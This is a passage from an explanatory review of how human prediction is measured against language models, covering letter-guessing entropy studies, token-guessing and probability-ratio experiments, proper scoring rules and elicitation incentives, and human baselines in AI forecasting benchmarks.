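The ranges in the table measure different things. Shannon's range shows the uncertainty about a single set of guesses. Cover and King's ranges show differences between people, and Moradi and colleagues' range mixes differences between people with differences between books.

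Mismatched texts once made people look much better than machines. In 1996 Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, asked what makes people "so much more efficient at estimating entropy than machines". People scored around 1.3 bits, while the usual figure for PPM, a compression method that predicts each character from the few before it, was 2.4. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, showed that much of this gap came from how the two were compared. The usual PPM figure was for a Thomas Hardy novel with all its punctuation and capitals. The program had also started without having seen any English, while the human participants had been reading it all their lives.

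Teahan and Cleary therefore scanned all six volumes of Malone's work on Jefferson, reduced them to 27 symbols and tested PPM on the last chapter of the volume Shannon had used. PPM needed 2.40 bits per character without training and 1.60 after training on the rest of the six volumes. Giving common letter pairs their own symbols lowered this to 1.49. The improved program needed 1.73 on the short passage that Cover and King had given their twelve bettors, so that passage may have been fairly hard to predict. The program still did worse than the bettors' average of 1.59, but better than the weakest bettor, who scored 1.90.

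### The Mechanical Turk experiment

Ren and colleagues wanted a large sample instead of these small ones, so they used Mechanical Turk to recruit 683 people living in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. They collected 172,954 predictions, compared with 1,600 in Shannon's study. The participants worked on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which were in capitals without punctuation and averaged 151 characters.

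The researchers also tried the betting game, but most participants quit before the end. Setting odds for 27 symbols at every letter was too demanding, and the researchers couldn't collect enough reliable data. Cover and King's participants had played it for hours, but they were academics at the university where the study took place. The betting game gives a more informative answer, but it may work only with a small and unusually patient group, which is a serious drawback for a claim about people in general.

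In the guessing game, the screen showed the text so far, the wrong letters already tried and the number of guesses left. Participants got as many guesses for each sentence as it had characters, so only someone who never made a mistake could reach the end. The average session stopped at around the 88th character. The researchers had considered letting people move on after one wrong guess, which would have been less tiring, but feared that some would then type letters at random.

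The cap kept the sessions short, but it makes one finding harder to interpret. The share of correct first guesses rose from below 20% at the first character to nearly 80% at the hundredth. Ren and colleagues take this as support for Shannon's finding that people benefit from up to 100 letters of context, and as evidence against earlier studies that found no benefit beyond about 32. But participants who needed many guesses ran out of them long before the hundredth character. More than 85% were still guessing at the 70th, and the number fell quickly after that. Some of the late improvement may therefore come from weaker participants and harder sentences dropping out. The entropy estimates use only the first 70 characters, where this should matter less.

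Ren and colleagues had enough data to check what a small study would have found. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the sessions, calculated the upper bound for each character position and extended the resulting curve to unlimited context. With 100 sessions per subset, the estimates averaged 1.34 bits, and the middle 90% ran from 1.12 to 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, they averaged 1.41 bits, and the middle 90% ran from 1.38 to 1.44.

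Small samples therefore give scattered results, which are also too low on average because small samples tend to miss rare events. If one letter in 100 takes exactly 15 guesses, a sample of 100 letters has a 37% chance of containing no such letter, and the formula then makes the text look more predictable than it is. Shannon had 100 observations for each position, so his upper bound may be too low for the same reason, although his smoothing probably offset some of the error.

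### Keeping only the best sessions

Ren and colleagues report 1.22 bits per character in their abstract, which is lower than any of these figures. To get it, they discarded the sessions that ended before the 70th character, ranked the rest by the average number of guesses per character and kept the best 1,000. At 4.5 characters per token, going from 1.41 to 1.22 bits reduces the perplexity from about 81 to about 45. The number of predictions and the average session length imply a total of about 2,000 sessions, so they kept roughly the better half.

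They did this because nobody supervised the participants, some may not have been native speakers, and some presumably weren't trying very hard. But the number of guesses per character is almost the same as the quantity they wanted to estimate, so selecting on it would have lowered the result even if all the participants had been equally able and careful. If 1,000 people toss a coin ten times each, the half with the most heads will average about 6.2 heads by chance alone.

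Each session was also one person working on one sentence, so an average participant with an easy sentence could rank among the best. So could anyone who found the sentence on the web and copied it, which the researchers admit they couldn't prevent. Some of the drop to 1.22 bits may reflect skill, but the published figures don't show how much. It would have been safer to select participants by their results on one set of sentences and score them on another, or to exclude people for reasons unrelated to their score, such as not being fluent in English.

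### The entropy of English and typical human skill

Ren and colleagues also justify the selection by their aim of measuring the entropy of English, which depends on how predictable the text is to the best possible predictor. Any real predictor, human or machine, can only give an upper bound on it, so the lowest valid bound is the most informative and a poor guesser adds nothing. This is why Shannon could reasonably hand out a dictionary and frequency tables, and Cover and King could combine twelve people's bets into a score that none of them reached individually.

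A human baseline should include people who guess poorly. Removing them, or giving everyone a dictionary, changes the group or the conditions that the claim is about. For a claim about ordinary adults, the 1.41 bits from all sessions is a better figure than 1.22, though it is still an upper bound calculated from guess counts and excludes the loss from poor calibration. Cover and King's average of 1.59 includes that loss, but it comes from academics who had hours to think about each line of text.

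Even as an estimate of entropy, the 1.22 is doubtful. An upper bound on a text's entropy applies to the whole text, but discarding the sessions with the most guesses also discards many of the hardest sentences. "The entropy of English" is also a loose expression. As Teahan and Cleary report, Cover and King stressed that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy.

Ren and colleagues compare their 1.22 bits with the 1.08 that Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, scored on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. They suggest that people may be unable to outperform such models at guessing characters, but add that the model could use several hundred characters of context and that its score came from exact probabilities instead of guess counts. The texts also differed, and the results from the four books show that this alone can shift a score by more than the 0.14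 bits separating the two results. Running the model on the same 225 newspaper sentences, each from its first letter, and counting its guesses would have removed all three differences.

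## Measuring how well people predict the next token

With 27 symbols, participants can keep guessing until they are right, or bet on every symbol. Neither method is practical with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Two of the best-known figures for how well people predict words come from studies or tables that, as far as anyone can tell, did not involve asking people to predict ordinary text.

### Where "humans have a perplexity of 12" came from

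On July 1, 2020, soon after OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk about it, announced in *Numenta Research Meeting* (2020). One of his slides listed a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 and about 12 for humans. By that comparison, GPT-3 still predicted text less well than humans did.

Shlegeris and colleagues found that the 20.5 is a perplexity per word on the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of newspaper text. They traced the 12 to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, who used a different collection, the One Billion Word Benchmark. This mismatch is a small problem, because the older model GPT-2 had scored only slightly worse on the One Billion Word Benchmark than on the Penn Tree Bank.

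Shen and colleagues estimated a human perplexity of 12 from ratings of sentences. People rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They calculated this ratio for the sentences each language model generated, then fitted a cubic curve relating the ratio to the model's perplexity. Human-written sentences had a ratio but no perplexity, so the researchers extended the curve to the human ratio and read off 12.

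Their best model was a small LSTM, a type of network common before the Transformer, and the human ratio lay far beyond that model's. A cubic curve has four adjustable coefficients, so it can fit a handful of points closely and still give almost any value outside their range.

Even a perfect fit would have measured only the perplexity a model needs before its sentences look human. People's own perplexity could be far higher, because a coherent writer needs only one good continuation, while a good predictor has to spread its probability over all the continuations that some writer might have chosen. GPT-2, for example, wrote worse than people but, as the experiments below suggest, predicted better. The letter experiments also give reason to doubt the estimate of 12. At 5.5 characters per word, a perplexity of 12 is equivalent to 0.65 bits per character, about half the figure for Cover and King's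 best bettor, though on a different text.

One commenter on the team's 2022 forum post argued that, because people build language models to write, a model reaches human level when judges can no longer tell a long passage of its text from one written by a person. Very few single tokens depend on whether a whole article is coherent, so a model can predict tokens very well and still fail this test. Another commenter objected that if the standard is whatever people write, people are perfect by definition and no model could surpass them. Judging passages and scoring token predictions are both legitimate measures, but judging passages supports claims about writing rather than prediction.

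### The human figure for LAMBADA

LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when that word depends on the passage as a whole. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, lists human perplexity on LAMBADA as "~1–2" and human accuracy as "95%+" in a table, compared with 8.6 and 63% for GPT-2. It gives no source for either human figure. The same table lists human perplexity on the Penn Tree Bank as "unknown", but a year later the slide compared a human perplexity of 12 with GPT-3's score on the same text.

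The forum post suggests that OpenAI made an educated guess based on how LAMBADA was built. The dataset includes only passages whose last word human readers managed to guess, so high human accuracy is almost inevitable. A perplexity between 1 and 2 may well be right for these passages, but on an ordinary web page many words are impossible to guess.

One forum commenter nevertheless inferred from the figure that GPT-3 still made about twice the error of a person, assumed that the same held for web text, and calculated that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times as much computing power. When Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on web text, they found that GPT-3 already predicted it much better than people did.

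### Guessing one token at a time

Shlegeris and colleagues, based mainly at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, ran two experiments in 2022 and published a revised account in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2024. The simpler experiment was a browser game in which players worked through a random segment of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each point they entered the token they thought most likely to come next, then saw the correct one before moving on to the next.

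The site rejected entries that weren't tokens, which reduced the trouble players had with word pieces. Players couldn't enter line breaks and a few other invisible tokens, so the researchers excluded the 6.3% of questions that involved them.

Sixty people played for $30 an hour. They were staff or advisers of the laboratory, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They made 18,530 guesses, and 29% were right. The 38 people who made at least 50 guesses got 30% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3.

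The 2022 post put GPT-3 at only 49%, and the revised paper doesn't explain the change. In the post, one player also beat a different model, which had 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). But that player made only 70 guesses, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Neither detail affects the main result, since even 49% is far above what people managed.

A reader of the post who tried the game for 20 minutes, and got about 20% right, reported guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned" and "drive" where it had "dedication". The player understood what the writer meant but got no credit for these guesses. Top-1 accuracy gives models no credit for near misses either, but a model has seen enough text to learn which of two synonyms writers tend to prefer.

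The test pages might also have been in the models' training data. Shlegeris and colleagues checked this for three of the models using passages from the Pile, the dataset those models were trained on. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1% right on passages from its training data and 48.3% on passages outside it. For the larger GPT-J, the figures were 57.9% and 58.0%. Memorization therefore can't explain much of the lead, at least for these models. The 48% is a useful reference point for a small model, though it was measured on similar text rather than the text the players saw.

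Tokenization explains more of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total. Their filter required a space both before and after the word, so it removed word pieces and punctuation, but also every word directly before a comma or full stop. The researchers are cautious about the cause in the paper, but Fabien Roger, who ran much of the analysis, later commented under the forum post that trouble with tokens was "a big reason" for the low human scores and that the original results were "slightly overstated". He remained confident that people do clearly worse than the smallest models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B.

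### What five hours of practice showed

The seven players who kept going for about five hours scored 26, 26, 27, 28, 31, 31 and 32%, no better overall than the 30% scored by everyone with at least 50 guesses. Some of the scores came from staff and advisers whom the team considered highly motivated, so it doesn't attribute the results to weak players.

However, each score is an average over a player's whole run. Someone who climbed steadily from 25% to 35% would finish with 30% and look as if they had learned nothing. Comparing the first half of each run with the second would have been a better test, but still a weak one. With 250 guesses in each half, the difference for a single player has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

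The result is evidence against rapid learning, because a typical player would have had to gain nearly 20 points to match the smallest model, and nobody came close. It is much weaker evidence against slow improvement that continues for months.

### Reconstructing a probability from ratios

The second experiment was an attempt to measure perplexity, which requires the probability that a person gives to the token that came next. Researchers can't ask for this probability directly, because naming the token gives away the answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested asking about two tokens at a time.

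In each round, the player read up to 120 tokens from the beginning of a web page and then saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token, and the other was generated from the same text by the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The player chose one of eleven buttons, from 99% down to 1%, to show how likely one candidate was compared with the other.

Call the real token y, and let h(y) be the probability that the player would give it. For another token x, the answer supplies the ratio r(x) = h(x) / h(y). If the player considers x 75% likely and y 25%, the ratio is 3. A person's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1, so the ratios for the whole vocabulary, including a ratio of 1 for y itself, add up to:

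Σ r(x) = Σ h(x) / h(y) = 1 / h(y)

The probability of the real token is therefore one divided by the sum of the ratios. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "mat", "sofa" and "floor". The real word is "mat", and the player thinks each of the others is half as likely. The ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so the player gives "mat" a probability of 0.5.

A real vocabulary would require about 50,000 ratios for every prompt, nearly all of them for absurd continuations. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, estimates the sum from a few. The generator draws each token x with its own probability g(x), and the researchers divide the ratio by g(x), so that tokens which come up often count for less each time. Over many draws, the average approaches the full sum:

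Σ g(x) × r(x) / g(x) = Σ r(x) = 1 / h(y)

Multiplying by g(y), the generator's probability for the real token, gives the estimate that the study uses. With n draws x₁ to xₙ:

g(y) / h(y) ≈ (1/n) × Σ r(xᵢ) × g(y) / g(xᵢ)

If player and generator agree completely, every term on the right is 1. The last step is to take the logarithm of this average for each prompt, and then the mean over all N prompts:

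L(human) − L(generator) ≈ (1/N) × Σ log₂ [(1/n) × Σ r(xᵢ) × g(y) / g(xᵢ)]

The left side is how many more bits people lose per token than the generator does. The researchers can calculate the generator's log loss exactly, so they add it to this difference and raise two to the sum to get a human perplexity. Measuring the difference gives a steadier result than measuring the human loss alone, because a rare surname, for example, causes a high loss for both people and the generator, and much of that loss cancels out.

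### Why an ordinary log score would fail

Players know that one of the two tokens comes from a language model, which gives them a reason not to report how likely they find each token from the text alone. Suppose a player considers x three times as likely as y, while the generator gives x a probability of 0.2 and y 0.05. The estimator requires the player to answer 75% for x.

This pair could have appeared in two ways. If x is real, the generator must have produced y, which has a relative weight of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. If y is real, the generator must have produced x, which has a weight of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The chance that x is real is therefore 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. The player finds x more natural, but the generator is four times as likely to produce x as y, so x is more likely to be the generated token.

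Under an ordinary log score, the player would score best by answering 43%, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the player finds x less likely than y. A player who believed that the generator imitates web text perfectly would answer 50% every time, revealing nothing about which token they find more likely.

The solution in the paper by Shlegeris and colleagues is to weight the reward by the generator's probability for the token that turns out to be real. If the player answers p for x, the reward is:

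g(x) × log p if x is real, and g(y) × log(1 − p) if y is real

In the example, the expected reward is proportional to 0.15 × 0.2 × log p + 0.2 × 0.05 × log(1 − p), which is 0.03 × log p + 0.01 × log(1 − p). An expression of this form is highest when p equals the first coefficient divided by the sum of both, so the best answer is now 0.03 / 0.04, or 75%.

This works for any pair because both coefficients contain the product g(x) × g(y), which cancels and leaves h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)). Players don't need to know the generator's probabilities or estimate them correctly. If y was the real token in the example, the answer contributes the term 3 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.75 to the estimate. Taken alone, that term implies that the player gives y a probability of 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%, slightly more than the generator does.

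### How far to trust the human perplexity

By this method, people had a higher perplexity than every language model in the comparison, including a two-layer network with 14 million parameters that the team had trained as a minimal example. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis uses 1,640 comparisons from 19 people who answered a set of 40 questions and 11 who answered a set of 80.

The method has several weaknesses, which don't all bias the result in the same direction. One is its assumption that all players have the same probabilities in mind, which the team itself called "dubious". Different players judged the real token against different alternatives, and the estimator pools their ratios as if they came from one person. Disagreement between players therefore raises the estimated loss. Suppose half the players give the real token a probability of 50% and the others 5%. Their individual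 losses are 1 bit and 4.3 bits, an average of 2.7. But the estimator averages one divided by the probability, which is 2 for the first group and 20 for the second. That average is 11, which gives a loss of 3.5 bits. A single model's loss isn't raised in this way, because the model always uses the same set of probabilities.

There were also only 120 prompts, 80 of them from eight texts, which is a small sample given how much log loss varies from token to token. The error bars reflect the variation between prompts. The researchers also repeated the analysis with random halves of the participants, and people did worse than the models each time, so a few very weak players can't explain the gap.

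Heavy tails make people's scores look better than they should. The sum of ratios includes tokens that a player finds plausible but the generator rarely draws. With about ten draws per prompt, these tokens usually don't appear, so the method overestimates the player's probability for the real token. If half of a player's probability lies on tokens that never appear, the method understates the loss by one bit. The team tested the method on models whose true loss it knew and found errors of up to 0.5 bits with about 40 draws per prompt. The error is presumably larger with ten. Because it most favors players whose predictions differ most from the generator's, it can't explain why people did so badly.

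The eleven buttons have the opposite effect and raise the player's loss. Suppose the player and the generator both give the real token 50% and another token 0.1%. The true ratio is 1 to 500, but the lowest button, 1%, stands for 1 to 99. If that token is one of ten draws and the other nine terms are exactly 1, the restriction adds about 0.5 bits to the player's loss. If the player presses 10% instead of 1%, the added loss is 2.7 bits. One reader who tried the game reported that most of the lost points came from confusing cases that deserved 1% with cases that deserved 10%. This player still scored 747 points, close to the 12-layer GPT-2 model's 755 and far above the two-layer model's −55.

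To control for the buttons, the researchers also rounded the models' ratios to the nearest available answer. This was a good decision because it imposes the human answer format on the models with almost no extra work. They then tried coarser scales with five and three values, which raised the models' perplexity significantly but hardly changed people's. People evidently gained little from the finer steps, so the number of buttons probably didn't hold them back, though their use of the extreme ones may have.

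Rounding can't correct for players who misunderstood the scoring, and some did. One reader complained of earning only two points for a correct answer at 99%, and supposed that the token had been obvious to the model too. The published formula multiplies the weighted reward by 1,000 and sets an answer of 50% to zero, so a gain that small means the generator gave the token a probability of only about 0.3%, and the reader had the rule backwards. The instructions advised players to imagine that the false token was random, which leads to the right answers without any mathematics, but only if players follow the advice. The study paid $15 for roughly half an hour of answers, apparently regardless of score, so players had little reason to work out the rule.

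The ratio experiment shows that people using this interface give poorly calibrated estimates of how likely one token is relative to another. It doesn't provide a reliable figure for human perplexity. The accuracy experiment is better evidence that people predict tokens less well than models, because players didn't have to estimate probabilities. A repeat of the ratio experiment could remove one of its larger flaws by having each player judge many alternatives for the same prompt and calculating a separate loss for each player.

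### Studies with whole words

Other researchers have asked people to predict whole words instead of tokens. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) used the transcript of a podcast. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, 50 people together reached a top-1 accuracy of 28%, against 36% for GPT-2. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues, eight people filled in missing words and got 26% right, even though they could also see the words after the gap.

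| Predictor | Text | Task | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | OpenWebText | Next token | 29% |
| GPT-3 | OpenWebText | Next token | 56% (49% in the 2022 post) |
| GPT-Neo-125M | The Pile | Next token | 48% |
| GPT-J | The Pile | Next token | 58% |
| 50 people | Podcast transcript | Next word | 28% |
| GPT-2 | Podcast transcript | Next word | 36% |
| 8 people | Test sentences | Missing word | 26% |

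The human scores are very similar, but this is partly a coincidence, since the tasks and texts differ. The gap between people and the model is more informative. It was 8 points in the podcast study and 27 points between the token players and GPT-3. The podcast gap is probably smaller in part because people predicted whole words rather than tokens, and in part because they were compared with GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3. The podcast study also used only one transcript, which is a narrow sample of English.

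More recent research on people's guesses mostly tests whether models choose the same words as people, not whether models or people predict better. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) is an example. This research relies on the cloze task, in which many people complete the same sentence and the share who give a certain word serves as its probability.

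Estimating human perplexity from sentence completions fails for rare words, although it might look simpler than using pairs of tokens. In one of Oh and Linzen's examples, 41 people completed the sentence, so the lowest probability above zero that a word could get was 2.4%. If none of them thought of the real next word, its probability is zero and the log loss is infinite. Oh and Linzen estimate that telling two unlikely words apart would take many millions of participants. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) presents evidence that this low resolution is one reason why probabilities from language models predict reading effort better than cloze probabilities do. The ratio method has an advantage here because players can judge words they would never have thought of.

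### Prediction since these experiments

The successors to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo predict text better, although progress has been uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, excluding the company's internal model. In that trend, log loss on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year.

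Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and attributes most of the progress between them to training that came after the prediction stage. It also cautions that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer and that OpenAI had little held-out text. A human baseline for this material would require programmers to guess a company's private code token by token, a task even further from ordinary reading than the web-page game.

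A reliable figure for human perplexity also would not show when a model becomes as capable as a person. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when the perplexity of the underlying model stays the same, the scores of reasoning models with downloadable weights on an index of general capability still rise about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall. Two models that predict text equally well can therefore differ widely in what they can do, so even a correct human figure on the 2020 slide would not have shown how far GPT-3 was from human ability.

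## Asking people for probabilities

In the ratio experiment with pairs of tokens, a poor score could mean that players knew little about the text or that they handled percentages badly. Any study that asks people for probabilities has this problem. Economists and forecasting researchers have mostly studied it by asking participants for a single number on a yes-or-no question, such as whether inflation will be above 3% next month. How well that number reflects what the participant knows depends on the elicitation, which is the procedure that turns a belief into a recorded answer. The score, the answer scale and the payment matter most.

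### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (q − o)²

where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The log score is the familiar log loss applied to one question, so it is −log₂ q if the event happens and −log₂(1 − q) if it doesn't. Saying 80% then costs 0.32 or 2.32 bits, and saying 50% always costs 1 bit.

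Both scores are proper, meaning that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is p and states q. Their expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The answer affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The expected log score is:

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

The slope of the expected loss is proportional to (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), so the loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. People again do best by reporting the probability they believe. The plain distance between q and o doesn't have this property. Someone who is 70% sure would have an expected distance of 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

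Both scores reward honesty, but the log score penalizes the same mistake much more heavily near certainty. Take someone who says 90% about events that happen 99% of the time. On the log score, this person loses an average of 0.184 bits per question, about 0.10 more than the 0.081 they would have lost by saying 99%. On the Brier score, the extra loss is (0.90 − 0.99)², or about 0.008. As a share of the loss from always saying 50%, the extra loss is 10% on the log score and 3% on the Brier score.

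This can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the questions concern events that are 99% likely and the other half are coin tosses. The cautious person says 90% for the first half and 50% for the tosses. A model correctly says 99% for the first half but says 65% for the tosses, which adds 0.068 bits or 0.0225 Brier points to its expected penalty on each toss. The person wins on the Brier score (an average excess of 0.004 against 0.011) and the model wins on the log score (0.034 bits against 0.051). Because the choice of score can affect who wins, it is better to report both.

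Researchers can also estimate how much of a loss comes from using numbers poorly. They take half of the questions, check how often events happened when participants said 90%, and substitute that frequency for every 90% in the other half. If the cautious person's 90% becomes 99%, the whole 0.10 bits disappears, and any remaining loss reflects what the person didn't know. The model should get the same correction, since its probabilities may be miscalibrated too. Most participants won't answer enough questions for an individual correction, and a correction for the whole group mixes cautious people with bold ones.

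### Scales, extremes and practice

An answer scale should let people express what they believe while limiting the penalty for slips. If the scale for a yes-or-no question stops at 99%, someone who is rightly certain loses only 0.0145 bits, and a wrong answer loses at most 6.6 bits instead of an infinite number. If the scale stops at 90%, someone who is rightly certain loses 0.15 bits on every question. Limits of 1% and 99% are therefore a reasonable default, except where the claim concerns rare events, because participants can't use that scale to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand. The same limits should apply to the model's answers.

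A slider in steps of one percentage point is easy to understand but coarse near 0% and 100%. It can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%, although the second answer implies a tenth of the chance of being wrong. Written as odds, these are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, which makes the difference clear. Odds therefore suit rare events better, but people who never gamble may need practice with them. Fixed buttons are quick to use and can be spaced by odds. Bets combine the answer with the payment, but most of the online participants in the letter-betting game gave up.

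Researchers can test a scale by telling people which probabilities to enter, so that any error must come from the scale or from carelessness. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and De Haan, 2022) used this method on Mechanical Turk to compare text boxes, sliders and two kinds of interactive chart, recording how accurately and quickly people reproduced each distribution.

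Calibration training instead tries to make participants better at judging their own confidence. They answer practice questions with known answers, then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who is right 99% of the time when they say "90%" has an 82% chance of getting 20 out of 20 such answers right, but a perfectly calibrated person has a 12% chance of doing the same. A perfect score on 20 answers therefore strongly suggests underconfidence but doesn't prove it, and even collecting that many at each of five levels takes 100 questions. The practice questions should resemble the real ones, because someone may be overconfident about geography and too cautious about the news.

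### Paying for honest answers

A proper score doesn't guarantee honest answers when money depends on it. Suppose a study pays $8 × (1 − Brier score). A participant who is 80% sure and says so gets $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. If they said 70%, they would get $7.28 or $4.08. Their average payment would fall by only 8 cents, from $6.72 to $6.64, while their lowest possible payment would rise by $1.20. Risk-averse people, who accept a lower average in return for less risk, may move their answers toward 50%, and the study will then record less confidence than they have.

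The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui (2013) introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, removes this motive by making the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. The participant wins if the prediction error is smaller than a random number. For a participant who believes an event is 80% likely, reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of winning $8 if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% lowers the overall chance to 83%. Since the participant ends up with either $8 or nothing whatever they say, a cautious answer can't make the payment safer, and an honest one gives the best chance of winning.

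People sometimes misreport a probability they know, even when honesty gives them the best chance of winning. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance on a slider. The right answer was on the screen, so a wrong one couldn't come from ignorance. All the students were told that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw how each slider position would affect their chance of winning for either urn, and it gave false answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a group without these figures. For probabilities other than 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%.

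In the group with the figures, false answers leaned toward 50%. Risk attitudes didn't predict who shaded their answers, but some students explained afterwards that they had noticed 50% was a safe answer, because it gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is. Shading also lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly. A student who is 99% sure and says 89% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the unlikely urn turns up, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% otherwise. This is almost the same misreport as in the earlier example, so it would hurt a human baseline in log loss far more than it hurts the student's winnings.

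A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each answer helped somewhat, bringing the rate of false answers to 32.5%. Another group saw no figures at first, but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. Their false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Calibration training should therefore give participants feedback on how often they were right, not on their winnings.

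*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias toward the center by reanalyzing the original data, which checks the calculations but doesn't test new people. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) reports a separate online experiment, in which the binarized rule took participants more time and effort and led to larger errors than simply asking them with no bonus for accuracy.

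A bonus may also get people to think harder, but these experiments can't show that, because reading a probability off a screen takes no thought, unlike forecasting an election. A reasonable compromise is to pay by a proper rule, tell participants truthfully that honest answers serve them best, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. When Danz and colleagues did this, one student in 60 asked. A prize for only the best few scores would remove the incentive to answer honestly, because a participant who needs to beat everyone else has reason to exaggerate and hope for luck.

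### ForecastBench's two groups of people

Comparisons between people and models using stated probabilities are most developed in forecasting. ForecastBench, a running test of predictions about future events, has had two human baselines from the start (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The first came from 500 members of the public recruited through Facebook and Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey. The second came from 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They also started with 20 questions each, but had nine days, and about halfway through they could read one another's forecasts and discuss them.

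Half of the scoring weight went to "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices or counts of protests. The rest went to "market" questions from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The researchers took the median forecast of each group on 200 questions. In the first results, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The model was level with the public overall and clearly behind the superforecasters. It was better than the public on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153) but worse on market questions (0.107 against 0.089).

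Unlike the public, the superforecasters had nine days and could talk to one another, so the gap of 0.025 between the groups doesn't measure how much better a superforecaster is than an ordinary person under the same conditions. That doesn't matter much for the claim that a model forecasts as well as people who do it seriously, but it would matter for a claim about human ability.

### One forecaster or a crowd

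A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. The reason is easiest to see with the average. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, a mean of 0.117. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. In general:

score of the average forecast = average score − variance of the forecasts

so pooling helps whenever people disagree. The median doesn't obey this formula exactly, but it benefits in much the same way. The public median in ForecastBench pooled about 49 forecasts per question and the superforecaster median about eight.

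"Superforecaster level" therefore usually means a standard harder to reach than that of a single superforecaster. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that definitions vary, but that recent studies use the combined predictions of several experts. About a year after the first results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. A reader of the post objected that this compared one model with a crowd, and suggested comparing one model with one forecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of forecasters.

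The objection was fair at the time, but it applies less to today's leading systems. Cassi AI's system, for example, combines forecasts from several models, so its answer is already an aggregate, like the forecast of a small crowd.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs both kinds of comparison. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament in early 2026 in which ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, faced AI forecasting programs, or bots, on 99 questions. As a team, the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. That interval includes zero, so the team comparison does not show a clear difference between bots and Pros. When forecasters were ranked individually, however, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot.

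Even the individual ranking depends on whether it uses total or average points. Metaculus uses the total, which rewards answering every question. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, came fifteenth after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, although its average per question would have put it fifth. A larger crowd also doesn't always help. In the following tournament, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, because the median of a crowd is less accurate when most of its members are weak.

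### Equal dates and equal information

People and models need to forecast on the same date, before anyone knows the answer. ForecastBench draws up its questions ten days before the deadline to leave time for the human survey, and releases them to the AI teams 24 hours before the deadline. Models may still benefit from a few extra days of news if participants answer the survey early.

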